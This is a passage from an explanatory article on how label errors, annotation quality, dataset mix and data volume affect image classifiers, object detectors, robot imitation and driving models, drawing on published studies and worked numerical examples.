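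The experiment was also less damaging than ordinary annotation errors, because it added random labels while keeping all the correct ones. In a real project, each wrong label replaces a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects and found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. With the same number of images, clean labels always gave better results.

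### One label per image, or three

A team that doubts its labels can pay for a second and third label on each image, or spend the money on more images. The formula gives a rough comparison. If each annotator is independently wrong 20% of the time, a single label is worth 0.36 of a clean one. If three annotators label each image and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. The majority label is worth (1 − 2 × 0.104)², or 0.63, of a clean one.

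Three labels on one image are therefore worth 0.63, while three images with one label each are worth 1.08. If images are free, labelling once is better. But images often cost money, because somebody has to drive the car, install the camera or get access to the patients. If an image costs as much as A labels, single labelling gives 0.36 for the price of A + 1 labels, and triple labelling gives 0.63 for the price of A + 3. The two break even when A is about 1.7, and triple labelling is better value above that.

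| Share of wrong labels | Worth of a single label | Errors after a majority of three | Worth of the majority label | Three labels pay if an image costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.7% | 0.97 | 9.0 labels |
| 10% | 0.64 | 2.8% | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 0.36 | 10.4% | 0.63 | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 0.16 | 21.6% | 0.32 | 1.0 labels |
| 40% | 0.04 | 35.2% | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |

When annotators are careful, collecting three labels per image is therefore rarely worthwhile unless the images are expensive. The webcam frames of Mount Fuji are free, so the formula favours labelling more of them once each. A photograph of a pedestrian in snow at night may cost as much as hundreds of labels, so checking its label adds little to the total. Voting takes fewer labels if a third annotator steps in only when the first two disagree. At h = 0.2 they disagree 32% of the time, so the same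 result takes 2.32 labels on average, and the break-even price of an image falls from 1.7 labels to about 0.8.

*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* reaches a similar conclusion from theory. The 2019 paper compares labelling each item once with collecting votes on it until its label is almost certainly right. Voting took slightly more labels in total.

All of this assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three ophthalmologists grade the same retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Each caught about 75% of the eyes that a panel of retina specialists had judged to have at least moderate disease. If their misses were independent, a majority of the three would catch 85%. The actual majority caught 83.8%, so the vote removed about as many errors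 as independence predicts, though it still missed one in six of these eyes.

### Repeated errors teach a rule

Voting doesn't correct a mistake that all the annotators make. Suppose the instructions for a set of street images don't mention people pushing bicycles, and every annotator decides not to count them as pedestrians. If these people make up 4% of the cases, only 4% of the labels are wrong, but the model learns to ignore people pushing bicycles because every label for them is wrong.

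The difference is easiest to see on a learning curve. With n clean labels, the classifier from the power-law example has an error of 5 + 40 × (n/1000)^(−0.3) percent. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the formula above makes n images worth 0.36 × n clean images, which raises the reducible part of the error by 36% at every size. If instead every image of one kind is mislabeled, and that kind makes up 4% of the total, the classifier gets all of those images wrong and does as well as usual on the rest.

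| Training images | Clean labels | 20% wrong at random | 4% wrong, all on one kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
| 1 million | 10.0% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| 100 million | 6.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |

Random errors do more harm with 10,000 images because there are five times as many of them, but concentrated errors do more harm with a million. The harm from random errors shrinks as the dataset grows, while the four points from the concentrated errors remain until somebody corrects the labels.

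Errors are systematic in this sense when they are concentrated, and learning theory has a precise version of the same point. Diochnos considers a saboteur who may flip any labels they choose within a random share of the images, below one half. This saboteur does no more harm than random noise would, because the right label keeps its majority on every kind of image. A saboteur who can also replace the images in that share can do much more harm. Suppose two candidate rules agree on everything except one rare kind of image. The saboteur can supply as many wrongly labelled images of that kind as there are correct ones, and then no learner can tell which rule is true, however much data it has. If the saboteur controls 10% of the examples, no method can guarantee an error below about 11%. Annotators don't do this deliberately, but a gap in their instructions concentrates their errors in much the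 same way.

Rolnick and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with twenty random labels for each clean one. They made one wrong digit increasingly common among the false labels. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until that wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one.

Real label errors are mostly concentrated among similar classes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had people check suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets and report that the errors were primarily systematic. For example, an annotator is far more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. Experiments that add random errors therefore tend to make label noise look less harmful than it is.

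### Wrong classes, missing objects and loose boxes

Object detection allows more kinds of annotation error than classification, because annotators have to find every object, name it and draw its box. In *Annotation quality versus quantity for object detection and instance segmentation*, Agnew and colleagues (2024) measured how these errors trade off against the number of images. They took subsets of COCO and ADE20K, two collections of everyday scenes, and deliberately gave objects the wrong class, deleted annotations, or made the outlines and boxes less accurate. They then trained three kinds of network (Mask R-CNN, YOLACT and Mask2Former) with different numbers of images and amounts of annotation error.

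Adding poorly annotated images still raised mAP, by an amount that depended on how badly the annotations had been degraded. Wrong classes lowered mAP most, followed by missing objects and then loose boxes.

This is fair evidence against throwing away mediocre labels, and it supports the view that quality and quantity substitute for each other. The ranking of the errors is less certain because it depends partly on how much of each error was added, and there is no natural way to say how far a box must shift to be as wrong as a wrong class. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) describes a similar experiment in which wrong classes again did the most damage, but false extra boxes came second and missing boxes third.

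The evidence on extra boxes conflicts. *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) reports that doubling the number of boxes in a set of aerial images, by adding false ones of random size, place and class, lowered average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 94.2 to 94.0. Braun and colleagues had also found random extra boxes harmless for pedestrians, but boxes around things that resemble people did real damage. A random box usually lands on a patch of road or sky that doesn't resemble any particular object, so its label contradicts thousands of others and has little effect on the network. The studies may disagree because their false boxes fall in different places.

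The total harm from each type of error also depends on how common it is. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared the original annotations of COCO's validation images with a careful new set. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, missing boxes amounted to 7.3% of the original number of boxes, misplaced boxes to 9.5%, and wrong classes to 0.3%. Wrong classes, which Agnew and colleagues found most harmful per error, were therefore by far the rarest, so a team that wants to improve a detection dataset should probably look for missing objects first.

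Missing labels lower a detector's accuracy even when they are missing at random. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst cite a study in which leaving 20% of the objects unlabeled cut mAP on the PASCAL VOC photographs from 70 to 65. In practice, annotators don't miss objects at random. Penquitt and colleagues found that they mostly overlooked small, partly hidden or tightly packed objects. A detector trained on such labels is consistently trained to treat those objects as background.

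### When six times the images added almost nothing

In *Factors in Finetuning Deep Model for Object Detection with Long-tail Distribution* (2016), Ouyang, Wang and colleagues adapted a pretrained network to find 200 kinds of object in the ImageNet detection contest. Training on 9,887 thoroughly annotated images gave an mAP of 39.0. Training on a different set of 60,658 images, about six times as many, gave 39.6. Its makers described the larger set as fully annotated, but many of its objects had no labels. Ouyang and colleagues named this as one reason for the small gain.

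Missing labels can't be the only reason the larger dataset added so little. The pretrained network scored 33.0 before it had seen any detection images and 40.3 after training on everything available, so the first 10,000 images had already supplied most of the possible gain. In another experiment on the same data, the researchers randomly removed three quarters of the annotated objects from the full training set, and the score fell only from 40.3 to 39.9. The quality of the remaining labels hadn't changed, and volume still hardly mattered. The 9,887 images also came from the same collection as the test images, which would have helped the smaller set. The result shows that a big dataset can be worth little more than a small one, but not how much of that was due to the missing labels. Filling in the missing boxes and retraining the network would have measured their effect.

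*PanorAMS* (2022) provides better evidence that annotation noise limits the benefit of more data. It describes a large set of city images that a program annotated and a smaller set with accurate boxes. The classes with the noisiest annotations gained the least from the extra training examples. For bridges, fewer than a quarter of the automatic boxes overlapped well with the correct ones, so adding more of these examples mostly adds misplaced boxes.

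### Does correcting the training labels pay?

There is less direct evidence than one would expect that correcting wrong labels helps. Ma et al. (2022), in *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, hired professional annotators to relabel parts of COCO and of Open Images, Google's public collection, with written guidelines for each category and inspectors to check the work. When they trained standard detectors on the new labels, performance rose for some categories and fell for others. Some of the drops might have occurred because the detectors learned the new labels' conventions but were tested on labels that followed the old ones.

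In 2015, Zhu and colleagues had every horse picture labelled twice and trained a detector only on the boxes that agreed across the two sessions. This made no significant difference to its performance. But their labels were already good, and their simple detectors could hardly benefit from better data of any kind.

Rechecking every label is usually too expensive, so researchers have built programs that flag suspicious ones for a person to check. Most flag places where a trained model's confident prediction differs from the annotation. These programs do well on errors that their inventors planted. The method in *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* caught nearly 80% of planted errors while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of the good boxes, but to catch as large a share of missing boxes, its rate of wrong flags had to rise to about 30%.

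Real errors are harder to find. Penquitt and colleagues tested three published methods on the real mistakes their new annotations had exposed. None did as well as a simple baseline, which lists the objects that a detector found and the annotators did not, sorted by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on COCO, the baseline found 51% of all the errors, and 38% of its suggestions were real errors, so a reviewer would check between two and three suggestions for each error found. That could still be a good use of money, because judging a suggested box takes less time than searching an image from scratch.

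### Errors in the test set

Some test images also have wrong labels, which distort the measured error but don't change the model. The formula for random errors applies here too. If a share h of the test labels is wrong, a model with true error R appears to have an error of h + (1 − 2h) × R. Even a perfect model would appear to have an error of h, so wrong test labels limit measured accuracy. They also shrink the differences between models. With 6% of the labels wrong, models with true errors of 5% and 10% would appear to have errors of 10.4% and 14.8%. Their order stays the same, but it takes more test images to establish it.

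Systematic labeling errors can change how models rank, because a model can learn them. If annotators consistently mislabel one breed of dog as another in both the training and test images, a model that copies the mistake outscores one that identifies the breed correctly.

Northcutt and colleagues searched for label errors in ten test sets, six of them image sets. A program compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged the doubtful cases, and five online workers then judged each one. The workers confirmed errors in about half of the flagged cases. By this count, an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, the count was 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or about 6%.

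These are minimum figures because they exclude errors that the program did not flag. When experts checked a random sample of the unflagged ImageNet images, they rejected the labels of 16%, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. But more than half of the rejected images showed both the labelled object and another on ImageNet's list, so their labels were incomplete rather than false. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a plainly wrong label and a plainly right alternative.

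Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 published ImageNet models with the errors removed, and the ranking hardly changed. On the mislabelled images alone, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large networks are better at reproducing systematic labelling mistakes. They estimate that if the share of correctable errors in ImageNet's test images rose from 3% to 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

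Some of this reversal may come from the method. The program used ResNet-50's predictions to find the errors, and the corrected labels were ResNet-50's suggestions, which workers then confirmed. The mislabelled set therefore consists of images that ResNet-50 tended to get right, which would give similar models such as ResNet-18 an advantage. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. The same trend appeared among 13 models on CIFAR-10, where the researchers used a different network to find the errors, so the effect is probably real but smaller than these rankings imply.

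### What the detection benchmarks leave out

For detection, the errors in test sets are larger. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four standard benchmarks. For each image, annotators marked everything that might be an object, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. The number of labeled objects rose 40% in COCO's 5,000 validation images, from 36,781 to 51,487, and 60% in KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on self-driving cars. It rose only 8.6% in PASCAL VOC and 5.1% in Cityscapes.

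These figures make the original annotators look more careless than they were. KITTI's makers told users to ignore some regions, and COCO allows one annotation to cover a whole group, while the new annotators marked each object separately. Many of the other added objects are tiny. Under the stricter count, which leaves out small and disputed objects, the missing boxes in KITTI fall from 57% of the original number of boxes to 2.4%. Experts who reviewed 600 of the COCO images judged that the original labels had missed about 13% of the visible objects and the new labels had missed 6%.

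The new labels changed the scores of detectors that had trained on the old ones. The first three detectors in the table trained on the benchmark's images. The other three are open-vocabulary detectors, which train on large general collections and look for whatever object a user names.

| Detector | COCO, old labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
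| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

On COCO, most detectors lost four or five points of mAP, mainly because they failed to find the added objects. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the rankings stayed largely stable. This holds for COCO and PASCAL VOC, where only closely ranked detectors swapped places, but on KITTI Grounding DINO went from fourth to first. The detectors trained on KITTI had learned from its systematically missing labels to leave out the same kinds of objects, and lost up to 51 points when those objects counted. The old scores couldn't show this because the test images left out the same objects. Whether it is a fault depends on the use. A car may not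 need to detect a vehicle 200 metres away, but its developers should know that the score doesn't measure whether it can.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst tried to calculate the highest score a model can reach on a benchmark with such disagreements. They used 5,000 images from LVIS, a detection dataset with 1,203 classes, that two people had annotated independently. Scoring one set of annotations against the other, as if it were a detector's output, gave 62.6 to 67.5 mAP. The best detectors already score at the upper end of this range. The researchers concluded that models are now powerful enough and that further progress on this benchmark needs cleaner test data.

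A detector could score above this range, because two annotators who both make mistakes agree with each other less often than a perfect detector would agree with either of them. In the two-class case with 20% random errors, two annotators agree on 68% of the images, while a perfect model agrees with each of them on 80%. The room for improvement above 67.5 may therefore be larger than calculated. Still, a detector's last few points on LVIS may reflect the annotators' habits.

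### Where careful labels count most

A poor test set can hide a real improvement, as the eye photographs showed. To improve Gulshan and colleagues' network for diabetic eye disease, Krause and colleagues asked three retina specialists to grade 3,737 photographs independently and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The team used these images, equal to 0.22% of the training set, only to choose settings such as the image resolution. The 1.67 million training photographs kept their ordinary grades.

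For moderate or worse disease, the area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.942 to 0.986. The AUC is the probability that the network scores a random diseased eye higher than a random healthy one. Krause and colleagues credit the small consensus set with much of the gain, but the new system also had over ten times as many training images, more detailed input images and a newer network design. Raising the resolution alone increased the older network's AUC to 0.960. No experiment compared the same system with and without the consensus labels, so their share of the gain is unknown.

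Wrong labels can also hide an improvement when they are used to score a model. The researchers tested whether higher resolution helped to detect even mild disease. The gain was under 1% when measured against a majority vote of the three specialists, but the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against their consensus after discussion. The first sign of the disease is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which fills a pixel or less at the old resolution and about seven at the new one. Of the 125 eyes that the specialists finally agreed had mild disease, the majority vote had labelled 58 healthy, so a network that correctly detected disease in those eyes was marked wrong. For moderate or worse disease, where the signs are larger, the gain was slightly bigger against the majority vote than against the consensus.

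Like Gulshan and colleagues, Northcutt and colleagues advise putting the most care into the labels that measure performance. This takes less work than improving every label, because the test set is usually a small part of the data. Krause and colleagues needed consensus grades for 5,695 photographs, including 1,958 in the final test set and the rest for tuning. Doing the same for the training set would have meant grading another 1.67 million.

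## Does covering more kinds of situation matter more than having more images?

Careful annotation can't help a model with scenes that its training images hardly contain. To see what such a gap costs, and how much it is worth paying to fill it, split the model's error by situation:

total error = w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …

Each w is the share of the model's use that falls in one situation, and each error is the model's error rate in that situation. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this formula. It holds exactly for accuracy and any other score that averages over test cases, but not for average precision.

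The weights depend on how the model is used, while the error in each situation depends mostly on how many training images show it. A situation's weight therefore need not match its share of the training images. Because of the long tail, each randomly collected batch of images shows very few of the rare situations.

### A day-and-night example

Suppose a team has 99,000 daytime images and only 1,000 night images, because its drivers work office hours. The model's error in each group is 100 × n^(−0.3) percent, where n is the number of images in that group, and a tenth of the model's use will be at night. The team can afford 10,000 more images. It can collect them as before, which would add 9,900 day images and 100 night images, or it can have its drivers collect the new images at night.

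| Training set | Day images | Night images | Error by day | Error at night | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99,000 | 1,000 | 3.17% | 12.59% | 4.11% |
| 10,000 more at random | 108,900 | 1,100 | 3.08% | 12.23% | 4.00% |
| 10,000 more at night | 99,000 | 11,000 | 3.17% | 6.13% | 3.47% |

Night driving accounts for a tenth of use but causes 31% of the starting error. The team would need about 77,000 random images to reach an error of 3.47%.

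About 380 night images would lower the total error as much as the 10,000 random ones do, so night images pay until each costs about 26 times as much as a random one. That premium shrinks as the gap fills. The first extra night image is worth about 31 random images, but after the team has added 10,000 of them, the next is worth only about two. (A later section looks at what rare images really cost.)

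The answer also depends heavily on how the team expects people to use the model. If only 1% of the use were at night, 10,000 night images would lower the total error by 0.06 points and 10,000 random ones by 0.09. A special trip to collect night images would then hardly be worthwhile, unless mistakes at night were more dangerous. A team can account for that danger by making the weights reflect how harmful an error is as well as how often it occurs.

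### The best mix

For a fixed number of images, the total error is lowest when adding one image to any group would reduce it by the same amount. If every group follows the same power law with exponent c, then w × n^(−(1+c)) must be equal across groups, where w is a group's share of use and n is its number of images. So n should be proportional to w^(1/(1+c)). With c = 0.3, night scenes that make up 10% of use should make up 15.6% of the dataset, and scenes that make up 1% of use should make up 2.8%.

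Rare situations should make up a larger share of the training set than of the images the model sees in use, even if the team cares only about average performance. Rolf and colleagues proved this for any number of groups, as long as the groups differ only in how common they are. It holds because an extra image reduces error more for a group that has few images.

In the example, 100,000 images in the best mix would have a total error of 3.55%. The old mix would need about 164,000 images to match that. If the 100,000 images instead matched the proportions of use, with 10,000 taken at night, the error would be 3.57%. So most of the gain comes from raising the share of night images from almost none to 10%, and raising it further to 16% adds little.

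Rolf and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They trained networks to classify small photographs by whether the subject moves by air or on land, and varied the share of animals (birds and horses) against vehicles (planes and cars) while keeping the number of images fixed. The overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the images, and hardly changed in between. Within that range, the separate errors on animals and vehicles could still change a lot, so two datasets that give the same overall error may give very different errors on each group.

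They also tried keeping the mix the same and giving the rarer images more weight in training. This helped when a group was very small, but less than a better mix did.

### Does one situation teach another?

For street scenes, daytime images do teach a model something about the night, although the day-and-night example assumes they don't. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime images still found about two thirds of the people at night.

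Rolf and colleagues allow for this with a second term. A group's error is then

a × (images of that group)^(−p) + b × (all images)^(−q) + floor

and b measures how much the group gains from everybody else's data. Suppose that in the example each group's error were 50 × (its own images)^(−0.3) + 50 × (all images)^(−0.3). About 770 night images would then match 10,000 random ones, and the break-even price would drop from 26 times to 13. Shared learning weakens the case for targeted collection, but it would have to be very strong to remove it.

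When Rolf and colleagues fitted this formula to the photographs of animals and vehicles, b was about zero for both groups. That is unsurprising, since pictures of birds probably teach a network little about planes. On photographs of skin lesions, which the network had to sort as benign or malignant, b was about zero for patients aged 55 or over, but the older patients' images did improve the network's results for younger patients. In three datasets without images, the total amount of data mattered more than the group's own share. The researchers warn against reading the fitted values too literally, because quite different values can fit the same results.

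That uncertainty matters when planning a collection from a small pilot. In a test on book reviews, the researchers drew ten pilots of 5,000 reviews each from two genres, fitted the formula to each pilot, and calculated the best mix for a new set of 40,000. The recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. It is much easier to tell that a group needs more data than to calculate how much.

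### New places or more recordings

The variety and volume of training data usually grow together, so it is hard to tell which one helped. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) separated them in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, where they taught a robot arm to copy people. A person performs a task with a hand-held gripper that records video and movement, and the movement serves as the label for the video.

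The tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded each task up to 120 times in each of 32 environments, using a different bottle or mouse in each environment. The researchers trained the robot on 1 to 32 of these environment-object pairs, using different fractions of the recordings, and tested it in eight new environments with new objects.

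The robot's shortfall from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of pairs. Extra recordings of the same pairs stopped helping early. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 total recordings, or about 50 per pair. In another experiment, with 64 objects spread over 16 environments, about 800 recordings did as well as 6,400.

Lin and colleagues then tried the method on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. For each, they collected 50 recordings in each of 32 environments, which took four people one afternoon. In new environments, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of the towel trials and 90% of the charger trials.

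This is the clearest evidence that adding variety helps more than adding repetition, and it came from more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. The finding applies once each pair has enough recordings, since the first few dozen did help. Variety also has diminishing returns. By the fitted power law, raising the score on the mouse task to 0.99 out of 1 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as the researchers had.

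The 32 environments were enough only because the robot's vision network was pretrained, as Ng's systems often are. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on their recordings, the score on the water task fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

### Rare manoeuvres in driving data

Self-driving research offers a test at a larger scale. Most self-driving models also learn by imitation. They predict the path a human driver took, so the recorded path is the label and nobody has to draw boxes.

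*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 4 million short driving recordings, about 30,000 hours, sorted into 23 types of scenario. The average distance between the predicted and actual paths fell as a power law of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188, so each doubling of the data reduced this error by about 12%.

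They then picked two types that the model handled badly. Judging by their names, one is a lane change towards a side road and the other a merge from a side road onto a highway. The researchers kept the training set at 2 million recordings but included more of these scenarios. Increasing the lane-change recordings from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error on that scenario by 33%, and increasing the merge recordings from 643 to 2,569 cut its error by about a quarter. Under the overall power law, a 33% reduction from adding recordings of all kinds would take about eight times as much data, or some 17 million recordings.

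These gains are limited to the two scenarios. The lane change made up 0.25% of the original set. If it is equally rare on the road, cutting its error by a third lowers the average error by well under 1%. The published results also leave out the scenarios that lost recordings to make room, though the loss must have been small, since fewer than 17,000 of the 2 million recordings were replaced at a time. A carmaker may still accept this trade-off, because a bad merge can kill someone.

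Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned the weighted-error idea into a procedure. They divided a pool of about 31,500 ten-second clips by city and ran small pilot trainings to estimate how much each city's clips would improve a driving score. For each city they fitted the curve

gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where a is the most that city's clips can add and τ sets how quickly they run out of value. A program then picked clips one at a time, always from the city that promised the largest next gain.

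Clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, but clips from Pittsburgh improved the score more steadily and overtook them. Clips from Las Vegas added little, and their benefit levelled off early. So the program took clips from Boston and Singapore first, then mainly from Pittsburgh, and used Las Vegas only when the other cities' clips had nearly run out. With 4,000 clips chosen this way, the model scored 84.3 out of 100, compared with 80.4 with 4,000 random clips. About 720 chosen clips gave the same score as 4,000 random ones.

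Coverage accounts for only part of this saving, because the program also ranked the clips within each city by how badly the current model drove on them. With up to about 800 added clips, ranking alone did almost as well as the full method, and the balance between groups mattered only with larger additions. On a pool that people had already curated for difficult traffic, the saving shrank from about 82% to between 60% and 70%. Dimlioglu and colleagues also list as a limitation that the method assumes each group's effect is separate, as in the day-and-night example.

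### What more driving still buys

The evidence for volume comes from the same field. Zheng and colleagues removed two scenario types from training, waiting to turn and steering around an obstacle at highway speed, and then tested the model on them. When trained on 50,000 recordings of the other 21 types, the model did clearly worse on the unseen types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the gap closed, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on some familiar scenarios. The researchers think the model combined what it had learned about high speeds with what it had learned about obstacles at low speeds. More recordings of other situations largely made up for the missing ones, which cannot happen in the example with separate groups.

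The largest of the driving studies, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), comes from the self-driving company Waymo and used 447,000 hours of driving. Its models learn from the positions of road users, roads and traffic lights rather than from raw images. The models kept improving, including when they drove in simulation, as model size, data and computing increased together. The best model for a given computing budget was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be, so a larger part of the budget went to data. The researchers suggest that driving models need more data to capture the less common ways people drive. This supports collecting more data as a way to cover more kinds of situation. The researchers had also filtered the dataset for variety and removed duplicates, so it was not a random sample.

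*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports more discouraging results from camera images. The NVIDIA team trained on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and measured the distance between the predicted and true positions after three seconds. They estimated from a fitted curve that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000.

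Those figures depend on the model as much as on the driving data. The fitted curve levels off only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so a 5% improvement would be most of the reduction the curve allows. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, 63% less data. For lane changes, which made up only 3% of the data, it needed 78% less.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the report on another driving model, also describes gains that nearly stopped. Raising the number of video segments from 100,000 to 500,000 cut the average error from 1.016 to 0.880 metres, but raising it to 2 million cut the error only to 0.874. The model was small for that much data, and its developers kept the number of training steps fixed, so each segment in the larger sets got less training time.

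Adding more ordinary driving recordings does not seem to teach a model how to recover from its own mistakes. When Naumann and colleagues let their models steer in a simulator, the distance driven before leaving the road stopped improving at 256 hours of training data, at around one kilometre. They attribute this partly to the models learning by imitation. Competent drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings hardly ever show how to get back, and a model that drifts slightly is soon in a situation it has never seen. They suggest adding recordings of such recoveries. However, their simulated test covered only two quiet highway scenes, and the Waymo models did keep improving in simulation. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the link between prediction tests and simulated driving as stronger in the Waymo study.

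### From 10 billion to 100 billion

Web images are the clearest case of volume and coverage increasing together. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion web images and their accompanying text. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. They then drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs, and trained networks on each set to match images with text.

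Every training run used 100 billion examples in total, so it went through the smallest set 100 times, the middle set ten times or the largest set once. Because the amount of computing was equal, any difference in results between the sets comes from having more distinct images. The table gives the error rates of the largest network.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
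| ImageNet, naming the object | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| COCO, finding the right caption | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Dollar Street, guessing the place | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made a significant difference on tests with images from many parts of the world (p = 0.002), but not on the standard tests, which mostly show Western scenes (p = 0.9 over the whole group of tests). Dollar Street is a collection of household objects photographed in homes around the world. A mid-sized network correctly identified where a Dollar Street photograph came from 35.9% of the time after training on the smaller set and 41.7% after training on the larger one.

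Both sides of the argument can use this result. Advocates of coverage can point out that 90 billion extra images barely improved scores on the usual benchmarks and helped only where the smaller set had few examples. But the larger volume added examples there, because the team collected more of everything rather than searching for rare material such as photographs of kitchens in poor countries. About 0.036% of the images have Telugu text, so growing the set from 10 billion to 100 billion images raised the number of Telugu pairs from 3.6 million to 36 million, and the Telugu results improved markedly.

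The gains were also narrower than they look from the headline number. Accuracy at guessing the place rose by several points, but accuracy at naming the objects in the same Dollar Street photographs rose by only 1.2 points, not much more than on ImageNet. The gap in accuracy between richer and poorer households stayed at about 30 points for all three network sizes. Most applications need the object's name rather than its country, and for them even 100 billion images left most of the problem unsolved.

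Wang and colleagues also tried to improve coverage by rebalancing their data. Seven under-represented languages together made up 0.8% of the data, and the researchers raised each one to 1% of what the network saw. Results improved in those languages and on the culturally diverse tests, and fell only slightly in the common languages. This agrees with the calculation of the best mix, in which a network can give up a few percent of its most plentiful data with almost no loss in performance. Wang and colleagues did not train on a smaller collection chosen for its geographic spread, so it remains unclear how much of the 100 billion examples such a collection could replace.

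### What quality filters remove

Many images in web datasets come with text that has nothing to do with the picture, so researchers often use an existing model to score each image-text pair and keep only the best. Wang and colleagues tested two such filters. One was CLIP, an OpenAI network that measures how well a picture matches its text, and the other was a model they trained on their own multilingual web data to recognise mismatched pairs. They kept 5 billion pairs with each filter and compared the results with those from an unfiltered English sample of the same size.

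CLIP's selection gave the best results on the Western-centred tests, but both filtered sets did worse on the other tests, particularly the culturally diverse ones. This is probably because filters remove good examples of things they don't recognise. If CLIP has rarely seen a certain dish or style of house, it will give a low score to an accurate caption for it, and the image and caption will be removed along with the bad pairs.

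So cleaning can damage coverage even as scores on the usual benchmarks improve. A team that discards doubtful images from a street or factory dataset runs the same risk, because unusual cases tend to look doubtful to both a model and a hurried annotator. Before deleting anything, the team can count what share of the images of each kind of situation it would lose.

### When mixing sources dilutes the best one

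Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that adding variety by combining several data sources is often no better than using one. They gathered images with text from six places, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, and trained CLIP networks on each.

To see how well each network coped with distribution shift, the researchers tested it on ImageNet and on related sets that show the same classes in other forms, such as sketches or objects in strange positions. When they plotted accuracy on the shifted test against accuracy on ImageNet, networks trained on data from the same source fell on a line. A higher line means that the networks lose less accuracy when the images change, which the researchers call effective robustness.

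No source was best at everything. Networks trained on Shutterstock images were the most robust on sketches, while those trained on Reddit images were the most robust on objects in unusual positions. When the researchers combined 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of images from general web pages, the line lay between those of the two sources, so the mixture was less robust than the better source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same line as the smaller mixture. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

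This doesn't mean that adding data made the networks less accurate. The measure is designed to exclude gains from training on more data, which move a network up along its line, so a network trained on 30 million pairs can be more accurate on sketches than one trained on 15 million and still count as no more robust. The result is a reason to doubt that a network trained on two sources will keep the strengths of both. Most of the experiments used 15 million pairs or fewer, which is tiny by later standards.

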